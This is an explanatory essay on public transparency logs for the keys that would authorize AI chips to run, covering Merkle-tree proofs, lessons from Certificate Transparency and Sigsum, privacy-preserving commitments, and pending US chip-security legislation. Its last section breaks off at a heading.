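# Public transparency logs for the keys that authorize AI chips

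## Keys that authorize AI chips, and how a public log works

AI chips are specialized processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Several researchers have proposed building these chips so that they stop working unless designated bodies keep approving their use. Each approval, or authorization, would be a digitally signed statement that lets chips run for a set time or amount of work. A digital signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret number, here called the authorization key, can produce and that anyone can check. The signer is the body that holds the key and decides whether to sign.

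Signers could shut down a large part of the world's AI computing, or keep a favoured customer's chips running during what everyone else believes is a general halt. A transparency log is a tool for catching such abuse. It is a public list to which entries can only be added, and mathematical proofs let outsiders check that nobody has deleted or altered one. Web browsers already depend on such logs for website certificates, and some software distributors use them for their releases. Nobody appears to run one for AI chips, and the chips that would need it exist only as designs.

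### Two ways to make a chip depend on a signature

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, sketched a way to "soft-pause" AI in *d/acc*. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment, to give it time to prepare. Industrial AI hardware would contain a small trusted chip that lets the machine run only if it gets three signatures each week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military affiliation. Any one body could therefore stop every machine by withholding its signature, and machines could run through a pause only if all three bodies cooperated or all three keys were stolen.

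The signatures are device-independent, meaning that one set works for every machine. Buterin's reason is that governments that order a shutdown by law tend to exempt their own militaries, and exemptions are impractical when the signatures that keep one data centre running also work for every other. He suggests that the hardware could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. Such a proof is cryptographic and reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement it proves. This requirement would stop the three bodies from authorizing a favoured operator in private, because the signatures would have to be public before they worked, and everyone else could then use them.

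Buterin gives the idea a few paragraphs in a long essay, as a fallback in case legal liability for AI harms proves too weak. Buterin also considers it a stopgap, since what takes a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years. Buterin doesn't mention that a device-independent signature has to specify a period, such as a particular week, and that the chip has to track the date. If the chip only counted signatures, an owner could leave machines in a warehouse for a year, save the 52 weekly sets published during that time, and then use them to run the machines through the first year of a pause.

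James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a circuit in far more detail. The design scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across each AI chip. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip cannot work without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and requires its own permission.

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number meant for a single use, 128 bits long.
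2. The chip exports the nonce, probably by way of its owner, to the signer.
3. The signer signs a licence that is valid for that nonce alone.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to a counter, the usage allowance.

The counter starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and drops by one with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block halts the logic it controls. Replaying an old licence doesn't work because the next nonce will be different. The chip has thousands of blocks so that someone with a stolen chip would have to disable most of them without damaging the working circuitry right beside them. At about 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take up roughly 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, which has 80 billion transistors.

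Each licence in Petrie's design works for only one nonce in one circuit, so the signer can license one chip and refuse another. This is useful against thieves and smugglers, but it also allows the favouritism that Buterin wanted to rule out. A full record of these per-chip licences would run to trillions of entries. Petrie leaves open who should decide on licences, but mentions domestic regulators or the members of an international agreement.

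Theft of the authorization key would be the worst failure, because the thief could produce unlimited valid licences. Petrie recommends guarding against it with a quorum, which requires several independent parties to cooperate to sign, hardware security modules, which are devices that sign with a key without letting it leave them, and separate keys for separate batches of chips. These measures make theft harder, but they do not let outsiders see what the key has signed.

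Petrie would also include some blocks of other types, in case somebody breaks the main cryptography. Some of these blocks rely on a secret they share with the signer. This is a sensible precaution for the chip, but it makes a public log harder to check, because a reader without the secret cannot tell a valid licence of this kind from random digits.

### Why stopping chips means not signing

In both designs, the signers stop the chips by withholding fresh permission to run. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the train control that applies the brakes when the driver lets go. As Petrie points out, there is no reliable way to deliver an "off" command to a chip in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and with no internet connection. An owner could keep the chip running by blocking such a command, but blocking messages doesn't help if the chip needs fresh permission.

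Halting chips by withholding new authorizations takes time, because chips keep running until their current authorization is used up. That could take a week in Buterin's scheme and perhaps several days in Petrie's, where longer licences keep chips running if the network connection fails. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a signer has decided to halt the world's AI chips or its server has crashed.

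### Hashes and signatures

A transparency log needs only two cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice for logs, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same output, and changing one comma gives an output with no visible relation to the old one. No publicly known method can find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Someone who has kept only a document's hash can therefore check later whether a copy matches the original exactly.

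The other tool is the digital signature. A signer generates two linked numbers, a private key to keep secret and a public key to hand out. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if either has been altered. Petrie's main design uses a widely deployed signature scheme, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. The chip needs to store only the public key, so it holds no secret for an attacker to extract.

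The reason for having a log is that a signature doesn't show what else the same key has signed. If a signer approves one licence in public and a thousand in private, the public licence carries no trace of the others. A thief with a copy of the key can also make signatures that are just as valid as the owner's.

### A tree of eight entries

Suppose a log records the soft pause. Three signers, A, B and C, each publish one signature a week. Entries 1 to 3 are their signatures for week one, and entries 4 to 6 are those for week two. Entries 7 and 8 are A's and B's signatures for week three, which C has not signed for yet.

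A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised in 1979, lets anyone check a single entry without having all the others, which they would need if the operator published only one hash of the whole list. For a list of eight entries, the operator first hashes each entry to get *h1* to *h8*. The operator then hashes *h1* and *h2* together to get *h12*, *h3* and *h4* to get *h34*, and *h12* and *h34* to get *h1234*, and so on until a single hash, the root, remains.

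```
                     root8
                 /           \
          h1234                 h5678
         /     \               /     \
      h12       h34         h56       h78
      / \       / \         / \       / \
    h1   h2   h3   h4     h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Written out, with H for the hash function:

```
h12   = H(h1, h2)          h1234 = H(h12, h34)
h56   = H(h5, h6)          h5678 = H(h56, h78)
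root8 = H(h1234, h5678)
```

(Real logs put a 0 in front of the data when they hash an entry and a 1 when they hash a pair. Otherwise somebody could pass off two joined hashes from the middle of the tree as an entry.) The operator then signs the root together with the number of entries, here eight. This signed statement, called the tree head, is tiny but commits the operator to every entry and to their order, since changing any entry changes its hash, then the hash above that, and so on to the root.

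Now suppose a chip owner wants to know that entry 6, C's signature for week two, is really in the log. The owner has the entry and the tree head. The operator supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes *h5*, *h78* and *h1234*, and the owner computes:

```
h6    = H(entry 6)
h56   = H(h5, h6)          using h5 from the proof
h5678 = H(h56, h78)        using h78 from the proof
root  = H(h1234, h5678)    using h1234 from the proof
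```

If the result equals the root in the tree head, the entry is in the log. The owner can check this without seeing the other seven entries. To fake a proof for an entry that isn't in the log, the operator would have to find hashes that lead from that entry to the same root, which would require finding two different inputs with the same hash. Proofs stay short as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. A proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, for a log with a million entries, and about 30 hashes for a log with a billion.

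An inclusion proof concerns one moment. It does not rule out that the operator rewrote last week's entries this morning and signed a new tree head over the result. For that there is the consistency proof. Say a journalist saved the tree head at the end of week two, when the log had six entries. The tree was lopsided then, with the first four entries on one side and the last two on the other:

```
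root6 = H(h1234, h56)
```

Two entries later the journalist gets the new tree head and a consistency proof made up of *h1234*, *h56* and *h78*. Two calculations follow.

```
old root = H(h1234, h56)             must equal the saved root6
new root = H(h1234, H(h56, h78))     must equal the new root8
```

The proof works because both calculations use the same *h1234* and *h56*. Suppose the operator has since replaced C's week-two signature, which changes the hash of the sixth entry and therefore *h56*. If the operator supplies the original *h56*, the second calculation gives a root that does not match the doctored log. If the operator supplies the changed one, the first calculation no longer gives the root that the journalist saved. No value passes both checks after such a change, so the journalist has established that the first six entries are unchanged, using three hashes and without downloading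 any entries.

The tree cannot show whether a signature came from a thief or a legitimate signer, because it records both in the same way. An operator could also keep two trees, each internally consistent, and show them to different people. To guard against this attack, known as a split view, logs use witnesses, which are independent parties that check and cosign tree heads. The tree also cannot show why the ninth entry in the example is missing. C may have refused or may be having network trouble.

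### Where the method comes from

Logs of this kind grew out of a failure in web security. When a browser connects to a bank, it needs some assurance that the public key it receives is the bank's. This assurance comes from certificate authorities, which are organizations that browser makers have chosen to trust. They check that an applicant controls a domain name, then sign a certificate tying that name to a key. But nearly any trusted authority can sign for nearly any name, so the whole web is about as safe as the most careless authority.

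In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Somebody used one of them, for Google, to intercept the connections of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July but did not announce it. The false Google certificate became known at the end of August, when a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning from the Chrome browser. Chrome had detected the certificate because it carried a built-in list of Google's genuine keys, a protection that few other websites had. DigiNotar could not say for certain what its keys had signed, because its records were on machines that the intruder controlled. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, and it was bankrupt by late September.

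Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, whose specification Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Käsper published in 2013. Certificate authorities still sign certificates, but they also submit them to public logs. Log operators return a signed receipt for each certificate and add the certificate to a Merkle tree. Browsers check for the receipts, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack them. Monitors, which may be website owners or companies working for them, search the logs for certificates that nobody ordered. An authority can still sign a false certificate, but one that works in a browser will also be in a public log, where the owner of the name can find it.

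For AI chips, the signer would act as the certificate authority and the chip as the browser, but the analogy is imperfect. Browser makers can send out new rules every few weeks, while Petrie's chips have their public keys wired in for life. A bank knows which certificates it ordered, but it is less obvious who would recognize an improper licence for a chip in somebody else's data centre. The biggest difference is probably that declining to sign is the most consequential thing a chip signer can do, and Certificate Transparency keeps no record of certificates that an authority declined to sign.

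### How far chip licensing has got

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey from April, describes enforcement built into hardware as "largely theoretical" and treats Petrie's design for a hardware kill switch as the most detailed. Companies offer much milder tools. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review.

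The law so far is also about location. The nearest thing to a licensing statute is the US Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips and cosponsors the Act, once told Reuters he planned a stronger bill. It would have had regulators write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from booting without a proper export licence. The Act leaves out the boot rule, which would have come close to an authorization scheme. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the draft avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip's functions without due process. The draft puts off performance throttling until after a feasibility study.

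Exporters might be able to comply with the Chip Security Act without any new circuitry. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical reading by a non-lawyer, quotes that version's definition of a "chip security mechanism". The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and its examples include periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these options and would have a year from enactment to require one for exported chips. An amendment by Representative Bill Huizenga, in a text dated June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), also gives the department a year to issue its final rule, which may include a duty to report failed checks.

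In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected to the tracking mandates, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

As of 5 December 2026 the Act is not law, but it is close. Its sponsors are attaching it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that it was expected to go into the Senate's version with two other bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses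 Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the three bills needed, and expected the text of the defence package within days. But in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing.

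Even if Congress later wanted true authorization, the hardware would arrive well after the law. Petrie notes that new chips take years to design and manufacture, and that replacing older ones takes even longer. A block whose checks are fixed in silicon will accept any valid signature, logged or not, for as long as the chip lasts. For the chip itself to require proof of logging, its designers have to include that check before it is manufactured.

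## Deciding what to record and what to keep confidential

Chip designers can only build in a check for logging once they know what a log entry looks like. Google's Trillian project, which publishes open-source software for running transparency logs, has a planning guide called *Transparent Logging*. It begins with two questions: why are you logging, and what are you logging? The answer to the second should ideally fit in one sentence that leaves little room for interpretation. For example, Certificate Transparency logs record publicly trusted certificates.

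If a log for AI chips is meant to let anyone check that no chip ran on an authorization the public cannot see, it would have to contain every signed statement that a chip accepts as permission to run. Besides the signers' official decisions, this includes test authorizations signed by engineers and any badly formatted authorizations that a chip might accept. Trillian's developers advise log operators to be lenient about format as long as the signature is valid, since careless software may also accept a faulty certificate. A log for AI chips should likewise accept any signed statement that a chip would run on.

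### Claims that outsiders can test

Trillian's *Claimant Model* is a method for working out who needs to see what when one party acts on another's claim. The claimant makes the claim in a signed statement. The believer relies on the claim to do something they would not do if it were false. The verifier can check whether the claim is true, and reports false claims to an arbiter. The table shows these roles for web certificates, Trillian's own example, and for the two kinds of chip authorization.

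| Role | Web certificate | Weekly authorization for all chips | Per-chip licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | I may certify this key for this domain | I approved this week, once, for every chip | I approved this circuit for this customer and this much work |
| Claimant | Certificate authority | Signer | Signer |
| Believer | Browser | Chips, and everyone who observes a pause because they think others do | The same |
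| Verifier | Domain owner | Almost anyone | The customer, or an auditor who can see the customer's records |
| Arbiter | Browser maker | No obvious candidate | No obvious candidate |

A secret authorization cheats people who leave their own machines idle because they believe everyone else's have stopped. It does not harm the chip that accepts the improper signature. The people cheated must be able to find the authorization themselves, since the favoured customer is unlikely to hand it over. The part of Trillian's *Claimant Model* on logs describes this as their main purpose: verifiers can discover every claim that somebody relied on, without that party's help.

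The model requires that the claimant sign the statement, that a reader be able to reconstruct the claim from the statement alone, and that the claim be falsifiable. An entry that reads "renewed on the usual terms" fails the second requirement. "It is safe to run the world's AI chips this week" fails the third in practice, because nobody could show that it was false short of a catastrophe. "C approved week two once" passes, because a second, different approval for week two signed by C would refute it.

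One signature usually carries several claims, which different people can check. Google TrustFabric's tutorial *The Claimant Model* gives the example of a phone maker's software update. The maker's security team can check that the update has the stated hash and a unique version number, while an outside security company analyses it for malware. Likewise, anyone can check that C signed for week two, but only someone with access to the minutes of C's governing council can check that the council voted for it.

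The claim that no chip ran on an authorization hidden from the public is also falsifiable, since a single valid authorization missing from the log would refute it. But signers can only vouch for what they signed, and a log cannot prove that it is complete. The claim becomes credible only if the chips reject signatures without proof that they were logged.

Believers can act at once and leave the checking for later, which Trillian's developers call "trust but verify", or they can wait until somebody has checked. Browsers act at once, and a chip that needs new licences twice a day would have little choice but to do the same. Weekly authorizations leave time to check first, because signers could publish each one some days before its week begins. But chips would still accept the authorization when its week began, even if people had objected to it, so publishing a week ahead could delay a halt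 by a week.

### A sample entry

In the eight-entry log of the soft-pause example, entry 6 was C's signature for week two. In full, it might look like this:

```
type          authorization
signer        SHA-256 of C's public key: 7f3a...
sequence      2
period        Monday of week 2, 00:00 UTC, to Monday of week 3, 00:00 UTC
scope         all chips
legal basis   Article 9(2) of the treaty that set up C
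reasons       hash of a separate document: 9c1e...
disclose by   Monday of week 28
signature     C's signature, covering every line above
```

The entry identifies the signer by a hash of the public key and leaves out the key itself. Sigsum, a log design that records only signed hashes, does the same, because someone who finds a full key in a log may trust it just because it is there. Readers who have only the hash must get C's key from a source they already trust.

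The sequence number counts C's own signatures, whatever their position in the log. If C's next entry is numbered 4, number 3 is missing and C needs to explain why. If a second authorization numbered 2 appears anywhere with different contents, either C signed both or someone else has the key.

The period needs exact times in one time zone, because a calendar week starts 26 hours earlier in some places than in others. If the scope were narrower than "all chips", readers would see at a glance that the signer's authorization favoured someone. The legal basis gives the rule under which C acted, so that a lawyer can look it up and challenge the decision.

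The reasons go into a separate document, partly because they may be secret and partly because operators cannot remove text from a log without leaving a visible gap. That is a problem if the text turns out to contain personal data or something illegal to distribute. Sigsum's logs address this risk by hashing whatever signers submit, which makes it hard to plant chosen content. Logging a hash of the document also fixes its wording, so C cannot write a better justification a year later and pass it off as the original.

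A chip does not need the legal basis or the reasons, and its circuits should read as little as possible. C could therefore sign the fields the chip needs together with a single hash of all the others. If the signature did not cover that hash, C could show the public one legal basis for the authorization and show a court another.

Refusal statements can use the same fields under a different type, and key changes need their own type. For a per-chip licence, the scope would be the circuit's nonce, and the entry would also record the customer and the amount of work allowed.

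The log should also accept a valid authorization from anyone, so that a data-centre technician who finds an unlogged one can submit it. Trillian can reject duplicates, but a chip log should keep both entries when the same statement has two different signatures. The signature scheme in Petrie's main design usually gives a different signature each time, even for the same statement, so two signatures may mean that two people have the key.

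### How many entries there would be

Three signers who each sign once a week produce 156 entries a year. In Sigsum, whose entries are about as small as possible, each entry contains a 32-byte hash of the data, a 32-byte hash of the public key and a 64-byte signature, according to Niels Möller, who works on the project. At 128 bytes each, a year's entries would take up about 20 kilobytes. Even if the signers logged the full text of every authorization, anyone could read the whole log in an afternoon.

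For per-chip licences, Petrie assumes in a footnote that each of a million chips has 1,000 circuits, and that each circuit needs two licences per day for five years. That makes 2 billion licences a day and 3.65 trillion in total. The paper gives 36 trillion, about ten times too many. That total would be right for 10,000 circuits per chip, the number Petrie uses elsewhere to estimate chip area, so the two figures may come from different drafts. The error doesn't affect Petrie's argument that two random nonces will almost never coincide, but anyone planning a log should use 3.65 trillion or state that they are assuming 10,000 circuits per chip.

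At 128 bytes each, 2 billion entries a day come to 256 gigabytes daily, or 93 terabytes a year. A fast home internet connection could carry this. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that a log cannot prove that a search returned every matching entry, so a monitor has to download the whole log even to check a single customer's entries.

The harder problem is probably the rate, about 23,000 new entries per second. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) reports that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt began logging more than 2 million certificates a day in March 2018. Cloudflare's Nimbus, one of the logs that carried most of this load, developed performance problems. The chip log would take in a thousand times as many entries a day. Signatures that resist quantum computers, which Petrie wants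 for some of the circuits, would make the log even larger. One standard scheme has signatures of 2,420 bytes, which would bring the total to about 5 terabytes a day.

Signers can shrink the log by recording one hash for a whole batch of licences:

| What gets its own entry | Entries per day | Data per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every licence | 2 billion | 256 GB |
| Every chip, at each renewal | 2 million | 256 MB |
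| Every hour, for all chips together | 24 | 3 KB |

*Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to log web certificates that last only a day or so. The certificate authority puts many certificates into a Merkle tree and logs only the root, and each website shows a proof that its certificate belongs to that tree. A certificate authority can prepare months of certificates in advance, but a chip signer cannot, because each licence answers a nonce that the circuit has only just generated. The signer would have to collect an hour's requests, sign the licences, build the tree, log the root and only then send out the licences with their proofs.

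An hourly tree would hold about 83 million licences, and each proof would take 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. If every circuit got its own proof, the signer would send 1.7 terabytes of proofs a day, far more than the log saved. But circuits on the same chip could share most of their proofs.

Batching also makes favouritism easier to hide. A reader of the log sees only 24 hashes a day and cannot tell whether a batch covers 83 million licences or 84 million. The extra million would keep 1,000 chips running for half a day. Each entry should therefore include the number of licences in its batch, in a form the signer cannot fake. *SoK* (Hicks, 2023), a survey of log-based transparency, describes a Merkle tree in which every node also commits to the sum of the values below it. If each licence has a value of one, the root commits to the total number of licences. A signer who left favoured licences out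 of the total could not produce valid proofs for them, as long as the chips checked the sums as well as the hashes.

The total doesn't show who received the licences. Finding that out requires the full batch, which the signer could withhold even after its hash is in the log. The hash only lets someone check that a copy of the batch is genuine. A sensible rule would require at least two independent auditors to receive and store each batch before the log accepts its root.

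### What a public log gives away

Customers would have good reason to object if signers published every licence with the customer's name, even though this would remove the need for auditors. If each chip has 1,000 circuits and each circuit gets two licences a day, a customer who gets 200 million licences a day has 100,000 chips. Rivals and foreign intelligence services could watch that number rise as a new data centre opens. They would also see power cuts, because every circuit in Petrie's design needs a new licence after a restart.

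Certificate logs have already caused this kind of problem. A certificate names the servers it covers, and companies often choose names that describe what a server does. Scheitle and colleagues found 8.2 million logged names that began with "cpanel", a widely used tool for managing websites, and noted that such names could attract password attacks. They also set up decoy servers to see who was reading the logs, and found that outsiders were using the log data to pick targets for scanning within minutes of a certificate being issued.

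The certificate authority Symantec responded to such worries by running a special log that hid parts of names. Eskandarian and colleagues point out that browsers also exempt certificates from an organization's own private authority, which lets companies keep internal names out of the logs. If a chip log exposed too much, customers would press for similar exemptions. Militaries would probably get them first, which is the outcome Buterin wanted to rule out. Weekly authorizations that work for every chip avoid the problem because they contain no customer information.

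### Hiding a detail while fixing it in the record

Logging a hash of a customer's name doesn't conceal the name, because an attacker can hash a list of likely names and look for matches. Eskandarian and colleagues rejected hashed domain names for this reason. Few companies buy AI chips by the thousand, so the list of likely customers would be much shorter than a list of likely domain names.

A cryptographic commitment solves this by adding a long random number before hashing:

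```
plain hash    H("Customer 17")        anyone can test guesses
commitment    H("Customer 17", r)     r is a secret random number of 256 bits
```

Nobody can test a guess without knowing *r*. To open the commitment later, the signer publishes the name and *r*, and anyone can recompute the hash. The signer cannot claim that the customer was number 18 all along, because that would require finding a second input with the same hash. The reasons document needs its own random number, because "approved without objection" is easy to guess.

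Commitments do not hide the number of entries. Eskandarian and colleagues use this in their scheme, which keeps a company's main domain visible and hides only the rest of the name. A monitor who knows that the company ordered 40 certificates can raise the alarm at the 41st. For chips, showing a customer's name would again reveal the size of its fleet, because anyone could count its licences. Hiding the name as well would conceal the fleet's size, but the customer could then not notice that somebody had obtained licences in its name for smuggled chips. It is probably better to hide the names from the public and let auditors compare each customer's licences with its orders.

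Even a request for a proof can reveal which entry the requester cares about. Trillian's developers warn that when a tree head adds only one new entry, anyone who asks for a proof leading to that tree head is probably interested in that entry. Large batches that mix many customers' licences reduce this risk.

### Borrowing from sealed court orders

American judges face a similar problem when they approve surveillance. Law enforcement agencies sent Google 27,850 requests for user data in 2016, and courts often seal the orders behind such requests so that suspects don't find out. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget about sealed orders, so secrecy that was meant to be temporary becomes permanent. Secrecy also hides abuse. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

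*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a public ledger for sealed court orders. The judge posts a commitment to each order and at least the date the seal expires. The agency posts a commitment to the request it sends to the company and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over and a proof that the data stay within the order. The public can see that these steps took place and are consistent with each other, but can't see the target or the contents.

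Naming the exact order that a request matches could reveal too much, so Frankle and colleagues also built a proof that the request matches one of a group of up to 1,000 orders. A chip signer could use the same kind of proof to show that a customer is on an approved list without revealing which customer it is. If the legal basis is itself classified, an earlier scheme by Goldwasser and Park may help. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposed proofs that official actions are consistent with rulings the public cannot read, and the scheme can run on the Ethereum blockchain.

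Frankle and colleagues tested the proofs on a computer with 16 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. Each proof was 287 bytes long and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make. Checking one took a few milliseconds for the simpler kinds and about a third of a second for a match among 1,000. That is fast enough for court orders, which take hours or days of paperwork, and would be fast enough for one proof per customer per day. But at three seconds each, proofs for 2 billion licences a day would need about 70,000 such computers running around the clock. Software for these proofs has tended to get faster, but proving something about each customer is still a better plan than proving something about each circuit.

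Setting up the proofs requires random numbers that somebody must then destroy, because anyone who kept them could prove false statements. Several institutions can generate the numbers jointly, and the setup is safe if at least one of them is honest. For chips, rival governments could each take part, since none would have to trust the others.

The same paper shows how to publish totals without revealing the numbers behind them. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips. It picks three numbers that look random but add up to 100,000, such as 731,204, −512,880 and −118,324, and sends one to each of three bodies. Each body adds up what it received from all operators and publishes the result. The three results add up to the world total, and no body learns any operator's number unless all three collude. Frankle and colleagues tested a version with twelve appeals courts in place of the three bodies,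 and it summed simulated figures from 1,000 judges in under 20 seconds. Answering questions such as "how many judges issued more than ten orders?" took tens of minutes in the larger tests.

An operator could still report a false number. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a way to catch this, using certificates that record how much computing time went into a piece of work. If inspectors know how many chips an operator has, and the operator says they ran almost continuously, only the full set of certificates will account for all that time. Licences could serve the same purpose. If a chip registry, one of the measures covered in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists a million chips and the licences cover 600,000, inspectors can check whether the other 400,000 are switched off.

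Frankle and colleagues concede that no technology can guarantee that a ledger matches events in the real world. If an agency and a company agree to post nothing, the best hope is that a judge will ask for the records when the data come up in court. A signer and a favoured customer could make the same agreement. But designers can build chips to require the record before they run, which no e-mail server does.

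Delayed disclosure needs firm dates. In the sample entry, C must publish the reasons by week 28, and everyone can see if C does not. C might still lose the random number or refuse to release it, so C should deposit the document and the number with several independent bodies beforehand. The delay should also be short. Buterin's pause would last a year or two, so if licence details stayed secret for three years, others would discover cheating only after the pause ended. Six months would protect most commercial plans and still leave time to react.

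Signers can also misuse confidentiality rules. Hicks warns that an operator who may remove sensitive details before logging can also conceal other information, without attacking the log. The safest course is to fix in advance which fields a signer may never hide. These should include the type, signer, sequence number, period, disclosure date and total number of licences in each batch. For weekly authorizations, they can also include the scope and legal basis, which leaves only the reasons to seal.

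## Making a signature useless unless it has been logged

If signers choose what goes into the log, it will contain only the authorizations they are willing to show. Suppose a one-year pause is due to start in week 10. In week 8, one government persuades all three signers to secretly sign the authorizations for weeks 10 to 61 and hand them over. The 156 signatures take an afternoon to produce and, at 64 bytes each, total about 10 kilobytes. The signers then announce the pause and log a refusal for every week of it.

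If the chips check only signatures, the government loads three authorizations every Monday into its machines, which run while everyone else's stand idle. The authorizations are device-independent, so they would work in any data centre, but no other data centre has them. The log's consistency proofs still check out, and its sequence numbers have no gaps, because each secret authorization has the same number as the refusal that the signer published for that week. Someone would have to compare the two to see that the signer had signed both.

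If the chips also require proof of logging, the 156 signatures are useless until somebody submits them to the log. To run its chips in week 10, the government has to log that week's three authorizations, and anyone can then copy them and load them into their own machines. The government would probably wait until the last moment to log them, but its head start would last only until others noticed, which could take minutes if they had programs reading the log. Three colluding signers can still end a pause, but the public can see that it has ended, and everyone else can run their chips too.

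The zero-knowledge proof that Buterin suggested would serve the same purpose. An inclusion proof is simpler because it needs only ordinary hashing, and the authorization is public, so the proof doesn't need to keep anything secret.

Others can use a logged authorization only if the log contains everything that a chip reads. A Sigsum log contains only the signature and a hash of the signed statement. Outsiders could guess most of the text of a weekly authorization, but the sample entry above includes a hash of the reasons document, which nobody can guess if the signer added a secret random number. The government could log such an authorization, collect its proof and run its machines, while everyone else would see three unexplained entries from A, B and C and have no authorization to load. A chip log should therefore store the full text of each weekly authorization.

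Publishing licences also doesn't help other owners if the signers issue a separate one for each chip, because each licence is valid only for one circuit's nonce. Mandatory logging would then expose favouritism but wouldn't offset it.

### How Sigsum turns a signature into a proof

Sigsum is the closest working design. Its developers want every signature that a user's software accepts to be in a public log, even if an attacker controls the signer's key, the log itself and some of the witnesses. Sigsum's *Getting started* goes through the procedure on a test log, with a sample run from December 2025. With some details from the project's older design document, the steps are:

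1. The signer and the users settle on a trust policy. This short file lists the public keys of the log and its witnesses and says how many witnesses must cosign. The test policy has three witnesses and a quorum of two.
2. The signer hashes the data twice, signs the result, and sends the log the first hash, the signature and the public key.
3. The log computes the second hash for itself, checks the signature and adds an entry.
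4. The log signs a new tree head, and the witnesses cosign it if they find that the log has only grown.
5. About ten seconds after submitting, the signer gets back a small text file, the proof of logging. It contains the tree head, the cosignatures and the inclusion proof.
6. The signer distributes the data and the proof together. The user's software checks that a trusted key signed the data, that the hashes lead from the entry to the root, and that a known log and enough witnesses signed that root.

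The final check needs no network connection, and it still works if the log has since shut down. This suits AI chips well. Petrie suggests using storage devices to carry licences to a data centre whose network has failed, and the same devices could carry the proofs.

Readers of the guide can also confirm that verification fails if they change the data, delete the cosignatures or alter one of the hashes in the proof. A monitor program prints the new log entry, which is how a key's owner would learn of a signature that someone else had made.

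Sigsum's design has changed over time, so anyone planning a chip log should be careful about which of its documents they use. Version 0 of the Sigsum design document gives a wait of 5 to 10 minutes for a cosigned tree head, because witnesses then polled each log about once a minute. A later version of the log server lets the log query the witnesses itself, according to Sigsum's *ANNOUNCE* message, and drops a signature format borrowed from SSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers. A later summary by Möller shows that the developers have also dropped sharding, which tied each entry to a log's active period.

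Sigsum's *Documentation for users* describes the log protocol and the cosignature format as stable, and Sigsum's *ANNOUNCE* (2026) notice from March announced only minor corrections to the protocol. But the documentation still lists the formats for proofs and trust policies as work in progress, and these are the two that a chip would have to read. One small change in a 2026 update to Sigsum's C library made it ignore cosignatures that are not in a particular order, so it rejects some proofs that the previous version accepted. A software user can fix this by sorting the list, but a chip with a fixed rule would stop if the signers ever forgot which order it required.

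### Using timestamps against stockpiles

Each cosignature in a Sigsum proof includes the time when the witness made it. According to an older Sigsum interface specification, a signer can use these times to show that logging took place within some interval. Chips could also use them to enforce public notice. For example, a chip might accept an authorization for week 12 only if the cosignatures were made at least two days before week 12 begins. The chip would compare two dates that both arrive with the authorization, and the government in the earlier example would no longer have a head start.

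Designers could also make stockpiling much harder. In Petrie's scheme, nobody can sign a licence before the circuit has generated its nonce, although an owner could still build up the usage allowance by collecting one licence after another unless the designers cap the counter. A weekly authorization can't include a nonce from every chip, but it could include a public equivalent, such as the witnesses' cosignatures on a recent tree head, which nobody can predict without the witnesses' keys. If chips required cosignatures made less than two weeks before the authorized week, the signers could not sign in week 8 for week 61. The government would need the signers to keep colluding for the whole year, which is harder to arrange than collusion for one afternoon. However, the chip would have more data to read and more signatures to check.

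### Why a promise to log is weaker

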